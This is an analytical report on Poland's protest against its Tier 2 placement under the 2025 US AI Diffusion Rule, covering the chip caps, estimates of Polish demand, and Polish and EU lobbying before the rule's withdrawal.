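# Poland's protest against its Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

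## The US chip rule and why Poland was placed in Tier 2

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation of January 2025 that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January, a week before Joe Biden left office. Eighteen partner countries kept almost unrestricted access to the chips, countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them, and nearly all other countries got a quota. Poland was in the quota group, along with 16 other European Union members. Polish ministers protested, and the European Commission backed them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule.

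### What the chips do and why Washington controls them

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations over data, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that define its internal logic. Running the finished model for users takes more calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit both jobs because they perform many calculations at once, and developers link thousands of them in data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, the Colossus cluster at Elon Musk's xAI, used 200,000 AI chips. The hardware cost $7 billion and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

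The H100, a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022, is the usual point of comparison in arguments about the rule. According to IFP, a US think tank, the H100's processing performance is almost ten times the threshold for US export controls.

BIS first restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later, citing China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS said that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no controls applied. Chinese users could also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. US officials wanted to close both routes. They had unusual reach because most advanced chips,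 wherever they are made, depend on some US software or technology, and BIS claims jurisdiction over them on that ground.

The officials were worried about more than China's army. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

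### How the rule worked

BIS required a licence for exports of advanced chips to all destinations, then wrote exceptions and review policies that differed by country. These produced the three groups that commentators call tiers. The numbering is informal and varies between sources. O'Melveny's *Biden Administration Issues More Restrictions on Advanced Chips and AI Models* (2025), for instance, calls the embargoed countries Tier 1 and the close allies Tier 2. This report follows the common usage, in which Tier 1 is the close allies, Tier 2 is all other countries that are not embargoed, and Tier 3 is the embargoed countries.

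Buyers in Tier 1 could use a licence exception to import chips without a numerical limit, provided their headquarters and ultimate parent company were also in Tier 1. A Polish firm ordering a large batch of chips for a data centre in Germany would therefore have needed a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Tier 3. For Tier 2, it applied a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and a policy of denial after that.

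BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, rather than as a number of chips. The limit is 790,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips that BIS licenses for a country. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, equate this with roughly 50,000 H100s, which implies about 15,800 TPP per chip. Dividing the rule's other limits by 15,800 gives the round chip counts that officials and newspapers used.

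| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| Country cap with the full increase | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

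BIS measured the cap by total computing performance, so a country that bought chips more powerful than the H100 would have reached it with fewer chips. Chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap.

The regulation gives one allocation of 50,000 "for the period from 2025 to 2027" and specifies that it is a cumulative total. Some accounts wrongly describe it as a yearly allowance, possibly because the small-order exemption did renew every calendar year. Exports from before 2025 did not count, so the few thousand advanced chips already in Poland did not reduce its allocation. BIS named no figures for the years after 2027 because, according to the questions and answers in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), security needs and the AI industry were changing too fast.

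A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by giving assurances to the United States. Notes from Poland (2025), an English-language news service, reported from the White House announcement that this meant aligning the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the US. The regulation included a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty at publication.

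Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the cap. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the possibility that buyers could abuse this by setting up fictitious companies, each ordering up to 1,700 GPUs. BIS had partly addressed that risk by applying the allowance to the ultimate parent company and adding up shipments from all exporters, so one owner could not multiply the allowance through subsidiaries. Shell companies with no visible common owner would have been harder to catch.

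A company that BIS had vetted as a "national validated end user" could import far more chips. Its allowance grew each quarter to about 320,000 H100s in 2027, more than six times the host country's basic cap, and was separate from that cap. Each authorisation covered one country, so a company could seek a second to build elsewhere. An applicant had to meet US government standards for data-centre security, report its chip holdings twice a year, stay free of ties to foreign military and intelligence users of concern, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese producers. BIS also required an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States.

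Cloud companies from Tier 1 countries, chiefly the large American ones, had a separate authorisation that let them build in Tier 2 countries without using up the host's cap. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A Microsoft or Google data centre in Poland would therefore have counted towards the company's 7% limit for a single country and its 25% limit for all countries outside Tier 1, but not towards Poland's cap.

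The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, though Poland's dispute was about chips. It formally took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Most duties for companies were to start on 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. BIS said the delay would give those affected time to study the rule and respond.

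### Washington's case

Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that the rule was meant to keep China from getting US technology through third countries. Because the licence requirement applied worldwide, a broker could no longer avoid it by ordering from a country outside the controls. The Tier 2 cap also limited how many chips could be diverted if BIS misjudged some of the buyers.

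The caps had another purpose. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would ensure that infrastructure for training the most advanced models "remains in the United States and closely allied countries", while still spreading American AI abroad. The company allowances fit this purpose. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A Tier 2 country could therefore have had large data centres, but not the very largest.

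Officials also presented the rule as a reward for good controls. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, described the exempt 18 as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems in line with US security and foreign policy interests. Countries outside that group could get their cap doubled by improving their controls, but as Goujon and colleagues point out, the rule contained no path from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

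Outside analysts also saw commercial motives. Goujon and colleagues inferred that Washington wanted to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative, and PISM found "protectionist themes" in the rule's justification. The White House came close to stating such a motive when it promised to ensure that "US technology undergirds global AI use" (quoted in Notes from Poland).

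### The split in the European Union

Ten EU members were in Tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight exempt partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

That left 17 EU members off the exempt list. Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal were members before 2004. The other 13, including Poland, the Baltic countries and Croatia, were all the states that joined in 2004 or later.

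In a written answer to parliament dated 2 March, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, Standerski (2025), wrongly counted Luxembourg among the Tier 1 countries. Luxembourg is not on the regulation's list, nor is it in the codified version in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the US export regulations.

Sources routinely count 17 EU members in Tier 2, but Gibson Dunn lists Cyprus among the embargoed countries of Tier 3 because it appears in the country group that BIS used to define them. On a strict reading of the text, then, 16 members were in Tier 2 and Cyprus was worse off than Poland. The United States has eased its arms restrictions on Cyprus since 2022, but only for renewable one-year periods, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Cyprus Country Commercial Guide*.

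### Why Poland?

The regulation named the exempt countries and the embargoed ones, and put all others in Tier 2 by default. BIS did not need to find anything wrong with Poland to place it there. Explaining Poland's status therefore means explaining why it was not among the 18 exempt countries.

The official criteria suggest that Poland was placed in Tier 2 because of its export controls. In the preamble, as quoted by Gibson Dunn, BIS credited the Tier 1 governments with having "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". The firm concluded that the common factor among Tier 2 countries was a US belief that they had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that Tier 1 countries had. This explanation is the closest to the text, but it is hard to reconcile with how BIS treated Poland elsewhere. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 740* (2024),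 which lists the countries that get favourable terms for encryption exports, includes all 27 EU members. In December 2024, six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also exempted a group of partners from new licence requirements on chipmaking equipment, and Goujon and colleagues note that this group included every EU member except Cyprus and Malta.

Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel made a similar objection for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). They wrote that Poland and the Baltic states belong to key US export control systems and have committed to preventing diversion. Together, this evidence makes it hard to believe that the US generally distrusted Polish export controls. It does not prove that Poland's safeguards for finished AI chips were adequate, since encryption products and chipmaking tools are different goods.

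US officials might still have counted a risk of chip diversion against Poland. Gibson Dunn observed that Tier 2 mixed close allies with countries that US licensing officers already treated as evasion risks, so Poland's placement there is little indication of whether officials considered it a risk. BIS's press release mentioned "serious circumvention" in general terms and did not name any Tier 2 country where it had happened.

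On 23 January the opposition MP Krzysztof Szczucki asked the government whether the US could have imposed such drastic limits because Poland had not finished its law on the national cybersecurity system and had therefore failed to exclude "high-risk suppliers", a term usually understood to mean Chinese makers of network equipment. Standerski replied by describing Poland's cybersecurity spending, its incident response teams and their work with US agencies, but did not address the question about suppliers.

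Szczucki's idea is partly plausible. American officials plainly cared about Chinese equipment, and a phrase as broad as "technology protection regimes" could cover a supplier law. But the rule's explicit test for such equipment applied to companies seeking approval for their data centres, not to the assignment of countries to tiers. A gap in Polish law also cannot explain why the other 12 newer EU members, as well as Austria and Portugal, missed Tier 1.

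The second official criterion, a suitable technology ecosystem, is too vague to test. PISM called the classification unclear and thought the omission of Israel and Switzerland from Tier 1 was as questionable as that of many EU states. Judging only from the list, the US seems more likely to have chosen a few established technology partners than to have assessed each of the 27 EU members separately.

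When Polish officials asked US embassy staff on 14 January, the day after the announcement, the staff could not say which factors had kept Poland out of the first group. Standerski's account of later contacts, which runs to early February, contains no specific reason either.

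## Poland's case against Tier 2 and how much the cap would have hurt

The Polish government objected publicly on 15 January 2025, two days after the announcement. Krzysztof Gawkowski, deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, wrote on X that the decision was "incomprehensible for us" and "not based on any business-like premises", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Other politicians, scientists and business people also complained, some because they feared Poland would run short of chips and others because they objected to how Washington had ranked the country.

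### The Polish objections

Gawkowski's ministry complained about procedure. Its press office told PAP that nobody had ever consulted the ministry, and Gawkowski told reporters that the Americans had not even informed Poland of the decision. In a written answer to parliament on 9 March, Standerski (2025) said more cautiously that the ministry had no information that Washington had consulted the Polish side beforehand. That does not rule out contact with another part of the government, though the foreign ministry also spent that week asking the Americans for an explanation.

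The claim that the decision had no substantive basis is harder to defend, because BIS had published criteria, although it never explained how Poland fell short of them. Polish officials responded with evidence of good conduct. On 16 February Standerski (2025) told parliament that Poland had been a reliable cybersecurity partner for years, and that the state research institute NASK had set up an AI safety centre whose experts attended an international meeting in San Francisco. This evidence was relevant to Poland's general trustworthiness, but not to whether Poland could stop a buyer from passing chips on to China.

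Gawkowski also called the list "a bad signal for Poland" because it showed that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally". President Andrzej Duda said that Poland had ended up in "the second basket", among countries the United States did not consider its most trusted friends, and that this would hurt Poland. *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), an article by Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła in Small Wars Journal, is the source of that translation. It also quotes Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise, who thought the classification might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

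Poland's record as a buyer of American weapons made the ranking harder to accept. Small Wars Journal put Poland first among US allies by the size of its arms contracts in 2022–23, and cited its F-35 fighter jets as proof that Washington trusted it with sensitive technology. The comparison is imperfect because an air force can account for 32 aircraft more easily than a government can trace thousands of chips through commercial distributors. But the White House had described the exempt countries as "key allies and partners", Notes from Poland reported, which invited the comparison and made it hard for Polish politicians to see Poland's exclusion as a technical finding about export controls.

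Standerski raised a more practical objection in a radio interview on 15 January, saying that the limit made planning difficult, though it would not halt Polish AI development that year or the next. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025) reported his reasoning that the country list was provisional until 2027 and a new US administration could redraw it completely. Even if Poland was far below its cap, a ministry that wanted to buy a supercomputer in stages would have had to start the tender without knowing whether it could import the later batches.

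Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw and former head of the state-funded AI centre IDEAS NCBR, wrote that "yellow" countries (those in Tier 2, after their colour on a widely shared map) "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". He noted that the rule's drafters considered the caps sufficient for governments, medical providers and local businesses, which he took to mean that the caps would allow only ordinary applications.

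Sankowski had read the rule's aims correctly. PISM similarly concluded that 50,000 advanced GPUs would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but not enough in the longer term for private companies to create leading ones. An approved company could have imported far more, though still not enough to match the largest clusters.

However, money was a tighter constraint than the cap. The hardware for xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap would have cost about $1.75 billion. A week before the US announcement, Gawkowski had told parliament that a new AI Fund would receive 4.5 billion zloty (about €1.06 billion) in 2025. Even the whole fund would not have bought enough chips to reach the cap. The newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*, cited by Notes from Poland, observed that most of the fund was EU money that Poland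 would have spent anyway, and not only on AI.

On 27 January three associations representing Poland's information and communications technology (ICT) industry wrote to the US embassy in Warsaw, asking the new administration to move Poland to the first category. The Digital Poland Association, the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications, and the Polish Information Technology Society signed *A letter from the Polish ICT industry*, which cited Poland's position on NATO's eastern flank, its part in the missions in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its purchases of American arms. The associations also warned that the rule might hold back research, defence and telecommunications, and asked whether Polish developers would face limits on exporting their own models. But they conceded that, as of that day, the limits did not affect any specific AI project.

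### How many chips Poland needed

In an interview, Standerski put Poland's use at less than 10% of the cap, which means fewer than 5,000 GPUs. Notes from Poland reported this as current use, while CIJ Europe reported it as use over the coming year and wrongly treated the cap as annual.

PISM published a similar number two days later. Its English commentary said Poland had "around" 5,000 advanced GPUs, mainly at universities and research centres. The Polish original, *USA nakładają ograniczenia na eksport zaawansowanych układów scalonych* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025), said "at most" 5,000. PISM calculated that this stock was 10% of the cap, but the cap's effect depended on how many more chips Poland would import by the end of 2027.

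According to CIJ Europe, Standerski also said that Poland planned to double its computing capacity in 2025 with public money. If Poland started with fewer than 5,000 chips, it would need fewer than 5,000 more of the same power. Both reported meanings of his statement therefore imply about the same purchases for 2025.

Four months later, on 14 May, the day after BIS announced the rescission, foreign minister Radosław Sikorski said in an interview that Poland's quota for a two-year period "was five times more than we need". He called the affair "a storm in a teacup", as PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reported. With a quota of 50,000 chips, his estimate implies that Poland needed 10,000 over two years, or 5,000 a year.

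Standerski's figure is for one year and Sikorski's is for two, but both imply purchases of roughly 5,000 chips a year. Both ministers may have relied on the same government estimate, so their agreement does not strongly confirm the number. Sikorski also understated the cap's period, which was three calendar years rather than two. At 5,000 chips a year, Poland would have used 15,000 by the end of 2027, or 30% of its allocation.

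Sikorski could more easily play the matter down once the rule was on its way out, but his view of the quantity was not new. In January the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* had found that the limits exceeded Poland's near-term demand, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Industry experts told the newspaper that the restrictions could still stifle larger projects later and push affected countries towards Chinese suppliers. The newspaper's examples of such projects included the Polish language model Bielik, which is hard to reconcile with PISM's judgement that the cap would probably have been enough to train an effective model.

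Assuming a constant 5,000 chips a year may understate demand for a fast-growing technology. If Poland had instead doubled its capacity every year from a base of 5,000 chips, it would have needed 5,000 new chips in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 20,000 in 2027. That total of 35,000 is still only 70% of the basic cap.

### The plans that could have filled the cap

Days before the US announcement, Gawkowski had promised that Poland would become "a European leader in building AI factories" and complete the first one in 2025. In EU usage, an AI factory is a supercomputing centre whose specialist staff help companies and researchers use it. In February, Standerski named centres in Kraków and Poznań as the candidates and said the 2026 budget would provide about 200 million zloty to expand further centres. Poland was also putting €10 million into LUMI AI, a supercomputer planned for Finland, a Tier 1 country.

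These projects needed few chips relative to the rule's limits. W.Media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026) reported the launch of the Kraków project in May 2026, with just over 1,000 GPUs and several times the performance of Helios, Poland's fastest supercomputer at the time. If 1,000 chips were each three times as powerful as an H100, they would have taken up about 6% of the cap. If the chips were H100-class, the centre could have ordered them under the small-order exemption without using any of the cap.

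The AI gigafactory, a much larger data centre for training and running advanced models, is a more serious test of the cap's effect. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the funding initiative behind the EU programme in February 2025, after BIS had written the rule. Poland applied with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June, after the rescission. PAP's *Poland, Baltic States apply for EU funds to build AI GigaFactory* put the budget at €3 billion, 65% of it private.

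Estimates of the planned gigafactory's size varied widely. Poland Insight's *Poland’s planned AI gigafactories could strengthen Europe’s digital sovereignty* mentioned an application for around 30,000 GPUs, while Rzeczpospolita's *Polska w grze o gigafabrykę AI. Rząd zapalił zielone światło* (2026) linked to an article about a possible 100,000. If the chips were no more powerful than H100s, 30,000 would have fitted under the basic cap, while 100,000 would have used up even the doubled cap.

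By July 2026 Poland was seeking a site with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s at first and at least 75,000 later, but had not won one, according to Do Rzeczy's *Gigafabryka AI w Polsce?* (2026). The organisers expected to sign contracts in early 2027 and open the sites in 2028. In September Standerski said he had heard that three Polish consortia were preparing bids, according to netTG.pl's *Polska i Czechy mają porozumienie ws. gigafabryki AI*.

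| Estimate or plan | H100 equivalents | Share of basic cap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling public capacity in 2025 | under 5,000 | under 10% |
| Sikorski's estimate of need over two years | 10,000 | 20% |
| Doubling capacity every year, 2025 to 2027 | 35,000 | 70% |
| Gigafactory at opening, planned for 2028 | at least 25,000 | at least 50% |
| Gigafactory at full size | at least 75,000 | at least 150% |

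The cap would probably not have stopped Poland from buying chips before the end of 2027. Even if the gigafactory's first 25,000 chips had all arrived that year, on top of 15,000 for other users, the total would have been 40,000. If demand had doubled every year, adding the gigafactory would have brought the total to 60,000, over the basic cap but within the doubled one. That total likely counts some demand twice, because a gigafactory would itself account for much of the growth. Large private purchases outside these plans could have brought Poland closer to the cap.

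The full gigafactory would have exceeded the basic cap, but it is planned for after 2027, and BIS had set no figure for those years. Its operator might also have sought approval as a validated end user and imported chips outside the cap. Much of the demand is still a forecast. Standerski told *Rzeczpospolita* that Poland and the EU would each buy 17% of the computing power and that the private consortium would sell the rest (Notes from Poland, *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory*, 2026). Poland's share of the opening capacity would equal about 4,250 H100s, close to what Standerski had described in January 2025.

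### Foreign cloud companies and investors

Poland could also have lost data centres that foreign companies would otherwise have built there. The rule limited Tier 1 cloud companies to placing 7% of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country and 25% in all of them combined. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Poland, more than the country's own cap. But if it had placed the maximum in each of three Tier 2 countries, it would have had only 4% left for all the others.

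Poland would therefore have competed for a share of that 25% with every other Tier 2 country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that cloud companies favour places with cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and good financial incentives. Neighbouring Germany had no such limit. PISM expected the restrictions to hinder leading companies from developing data centres in Tier 2 countries. This worry seems better founded than one about a shortage of chips for Polish universities.

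Polish officials warned from the beginning that Tier 2 could make Poland less attractive to investors, raising the point at the 14 January meeting with US embassy staff. In February Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the decision could also affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). Dariusz Jemielniak, vice president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, spoke of a "silicon curtain" in TVP World's *Poland’s AI sector is lagging, experts say*.

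None of them put a figure on the loss, and the rule ended before companies had to comply, so there is little to measure. The later gigafactory contest, in which private bidders choose the site, suggests how the damage might have happened. Under the rule, a consortium comparing Poland with Germany in 2026 would have needed a US licence to build in Poland but not in Germany, and would not have known Poland's quota after 2027. It could have chosen Germany for those reasons even if Poland had most of its allocation left.

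### Chips or status

Only Sankowski objected mainly to the number of chips, and his objection concerned a kind of AI development that Poland could not yet afford. Standerski's planning argument was about access to chips in later years. The complaints about consultation and loyalty were about status, and a larger quota would not have answered them. The concern about investment involved both chip limits and status, since a company might avoid Poland because of the limits themselves or because Tier 2 seemed to show that the United States did not fully trust it.

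The MP Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska asked what the ministry had done to get the cap raised from 50,000 to 100,000. Standerski acknowledged that countries could ask for an increase, then listed meetings at which Poland had challenged its category. He mentioned no request for more chips. When she asked whether the ministry had prepared controls that it could offer Washington as a guarantee, he described further consultations but no such controls.

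Poland expected to use only a fraction of its quota, so negotiating a second 50,000 chips would have brought little practical benefit and might have looked like acceptance of Tier 2. Sikorski made the same point in May, after dismissing the shortage: "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups".

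## Lobbying in Washington and Brussels, January to May 2025

Polish officials began asking for a better tier the day after the announcement, and within three days they were pressing both the US State Department and the European Commission. The main record is three written replies that Standerski sent to members of the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, who had asked what the government was doing. The reply of 16 February mentions one meeting and says that Poland's embassy in Washington had been in touch with the US authorities since the day of the announcement. The reply of 2 March lists eight steps, and the one of 9 March lists ten. Both lists end on 6 February. The replies are the ministry's account of its own efforts, and they describe Polish requests more fully than American answers.

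### Meetings with the Americans

| Date in 2025 | Participants | Polish request or argument | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Polish officials and US embassy staff | Poland is among the closest US allies, and Tier 2 could put off investors | No explanation for Poland's tier |
| 15 January | Deputy foreign minister Jakub Wiśniewski and US ambassador Mark Brzezinski | Regret that Poland was not in the first group | Promise of technical and political consultations |
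| 16 January | Officials from three Polish ministries and Seth Center of the State Department | Change the decision in Poland's favour | Hint at a review, without details |
| 22 January | Deputy development minister Michał Baranowski and David De Falco of the Commerce Department | Unknown | Unknown |
| February | Gawkowski and US Vice President JD Vance | Roll back the limits on Poland | Unknown |
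| Before 14 May, exact date unknown | Sikorski and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Polish arguments against the limits | Unknown |

The first three meetings took place in the Biden administration's last week in office, so it would be up to the next administration to keep any promises made at them.

Gawkowski and the foreign ministry were not fully coordinated that week. On 15 January Gawkowski announced on X that he had asked the foreign minister for "determined and urgent measures". Paweł Wroński, the foreign ministry's spokesman, told PAP that the ministry had already started work on the matter. The meeting with embassy staff at the foreign ministry the day before Gawkowski's post supports Wroński's account.

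The talks on 16 January came closest to producing a concession. The Polish officials told Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, that Washington should change its decision and that the matter was sensitive because Poland had just taken over the Council presidency. According to Standerski, the US side suggested that it could review its decision on Poland. But the Commerce Department, not the State Department, had written the rule, and Biden's term ended four days later.

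Baranowski met De Falco, the Commerce Department's deputy assistant secretary for Europe and Eurasia, two days after Donald Trump took office. Standerski named both in his reply but did not report what they said. De Falco's post covered a region, so he probably did not have the authority to change the country list.

In the same week, Polish representatives held a series of meetings with American companies about the rule at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Some of these companies may have been useful allies, because the rule limited how much computing power the large American cloud companies could place in countries like Poland. Barbara Erling reported for Reuters in March that Microsoft was among the technology groups that urged Trump's team to ease the restrictions for a group of US allies.

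The account of the conversation with Vance also comes from Erling's report. Standerski told her that Gawkowski had talked to the vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris about rolling back the limits on Poland. The report includes no reply from Vance, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. Neither of Standerski's March letters to the Sejm mentions the conversation, although he wrote both after the summit. It may have been a brief exchange rather than a scheduled meeting.

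In the interview, Standerski described the dialogue with the new administration as "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" that Poland would move to Tier 1. He was less optimistic in his letter of 9 March, where he wrote that the Polish embassy was still trying to arrange a meeting with the new administration. He may have been counting informal contacts as dialogue, but nearly two months after Trump's inauguration, the ministry could not cite a formal meeting in Washington at which the new administration had discussed Poland's tier.

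Sikorski had better access. He spoke to Rubio by phone on 23 January and met him in Washington on 21 February, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski meets with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025). The ministry noted that no other European foreign minister from outside a group of five leading Western powers had yet met Rubio. Its summary of the meeting covers the war in Ukraine, frozen Russian assets, sanctions, and military and energy cooperation, but not chips. On 14 May, after the rescission announcement, Sikorski told the news site Onet that he had discussed the issue with Rubio and was glad that "he has taken our arguments into account", PAP reported. He did not say when they had discussed it. It may have been in February, since a short official summary can easily leave out a minor topic, or on another occasion.

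### The Commission's objection

The European Commission had protested before any of these meetings. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade expressed concern about limits on chip exports to "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that unrestricted sales to the EU were in America's economic and security interest, and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the US, "not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one.

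The commissioners issued this statement on Monday 13 January, not on 15 January as Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* reports. Their reference to "the US measures adopted today" points to the earlier date, which also appears in Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden* and Clarke's *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*.

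By 16 January Virkkunen had also telephoned Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department had issued the rule. Virkkunen told Standerski about the call that day, when he contacted her to complain that the American rules were arbitrary. He called this conversation a meeting in his letter of 2 March, but wrote on 9 March only that they had talked. According to Standerski, Virkkunen had told Raimondo that she was deeply concerned and that the limits would make it harder to build safe and trustworthy AI in Europe. Virkkunen also stressed that discrimination between EU members was contrary to the principles of the single market and that the EU expected the US to treat them all as Tier 1. Standerski did not report Raimondo's answer.

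The EU's single market lets goods, services and companies move between member countries with few barriers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restored barriers in two ways. US export controls continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, so a distributor in Germany would have needed an American licence to resell a large batch to a data centre in Poland. And because the restrictions depended on a company's ownership as well as its location, a Polish-owned company in Germany would have faced restrictions that its German-owned competitors would not.

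Members of the European Parliament argued in a formal question to the Commission that the division into tiers was a significant challenge to the single market and put the EU's common approach to AI at risk, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). PISM was surprised that the rule "strikes at the unity of the EU".

The single-market argument gave EU governments a strong reason to act together, but it gave Washington a weaker reason to change its position, because single-market law binds EU institutions and members, not the United States. American officials had also distinguished between EU members before, for instance when they left Cyprus and Malta out of the exemption for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The commissioners' other argument, that unrestricted sales to Europe would benefit the US, gave the new administration more reason to listen.

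### Using the Council presidency

The government that holds the Council presidency chairs most meetings of EU ministers and national officials. It can put a subject on the agenda and propose a common position, but the Commission negotiates trade matters with non-EU countries. Poland could therefore use the presidency to organise support, but it depended on the Commission to present the EU's case in Washington.

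On 21 January the Polish foreign ministry, acting as the presidency, gave a presentation on the rule to the Digital Diplomacy Network, a group of officials from EU foreign ministries. According to Standerski, the main conclusions were that the rule sent the wrong political signal about transatlantic cooperation and that Europe had to stay united on trade.

A week later the Presidency Committee adopted what Standerski called an "LTT" in his letter, presumably short for "lines to take", or agreed talking points. These went further than the January presentation. According to them, treating member states differently undermined the single digital market, broke up the EU as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent. The presidency also encouraged the Commission and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to talk to the US on behalf of the whole Union about lifting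 the restrictions.

Standerski took the same complaint to the European Parliament on 28 and 29 January, at hearings of its industry and internal market committees. He told them that the American decision was arbitrary and had no substantive basis. The European Parliament's *EP TODAY, Tuesday, 11 February* announced a debate of the full Parliament for that evening, with Virkkunen due to answer questions. The debate was to end without a resolution, so members could press the Commission but not vote on a position.

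The most concrete result of this work was a joint effort to prepare a response. *Exchanges with U.S. administration on AI chips*, a request for documents by Gennet and Haeck (2025), led the Commission's trade department to release an invitation, labelled 31 January, to an informal technical meeting on the rule. On 6 February member states, including Poland, sent the Commission their national positions at its request. The Commission said it would take the matter up with the new US administration. Standerski mentions no formal decision by the Council in his letters.

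### Tier 1 for Poland or for every member

Poland asked for equal treatment of all EU countries and also for a better status for itself. On 15 January Gawkowski said that the United States should treat all EU countries alike, and the presidency's talking points included the same position. But the officials who met Center the next day asked him to change the decision in Poland's favour, and the US side hinted at a review that concerned only Poland. In March Standerski again spoke to Reuters about Poland's own chance of reaching Tier 1.

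The case for moving Poland alone to Tier 1 could draw on its military ties to the United States and its record as an ally, as the industry associations did in their January letter to the US embassy. In CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, Chavez and Eitel made a similar case for Poland and the Baltic states, based on their close alignment with Washington. The case for all 27 EU members depended on their membership, so it also had to cover countries with weaker claims to American trust. Cyprus was the hardest of these because, on Gibson Dunn's reading, it was in Tier 3 and would have had to move up two tiers.

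Promoting Poland alone to Tier 1 would have been simpler for Washington and, in one respect, better for Poland. American cloud companies could have built there without using up their quota for countries outside Tier 1, while Czechia and the Baltic states would still have been competing for a share of it. But the single market would have remained divided. A Czech-owned company building a data centre in Poland would still have needed a licence for a large order, because its parent company was based in Czechia. Poland, which was chairing the Council, would also have had to explain why it had accepted an exemption that 16 other members lacked.

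The Commission evidently saw this possibility. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported on 11 February that the Commission was trying to coordinate a single response and had asked governments to tell it about their own talks with the Americans. Poland never had to choose, since no US official is on record as offering it a separate exemption.

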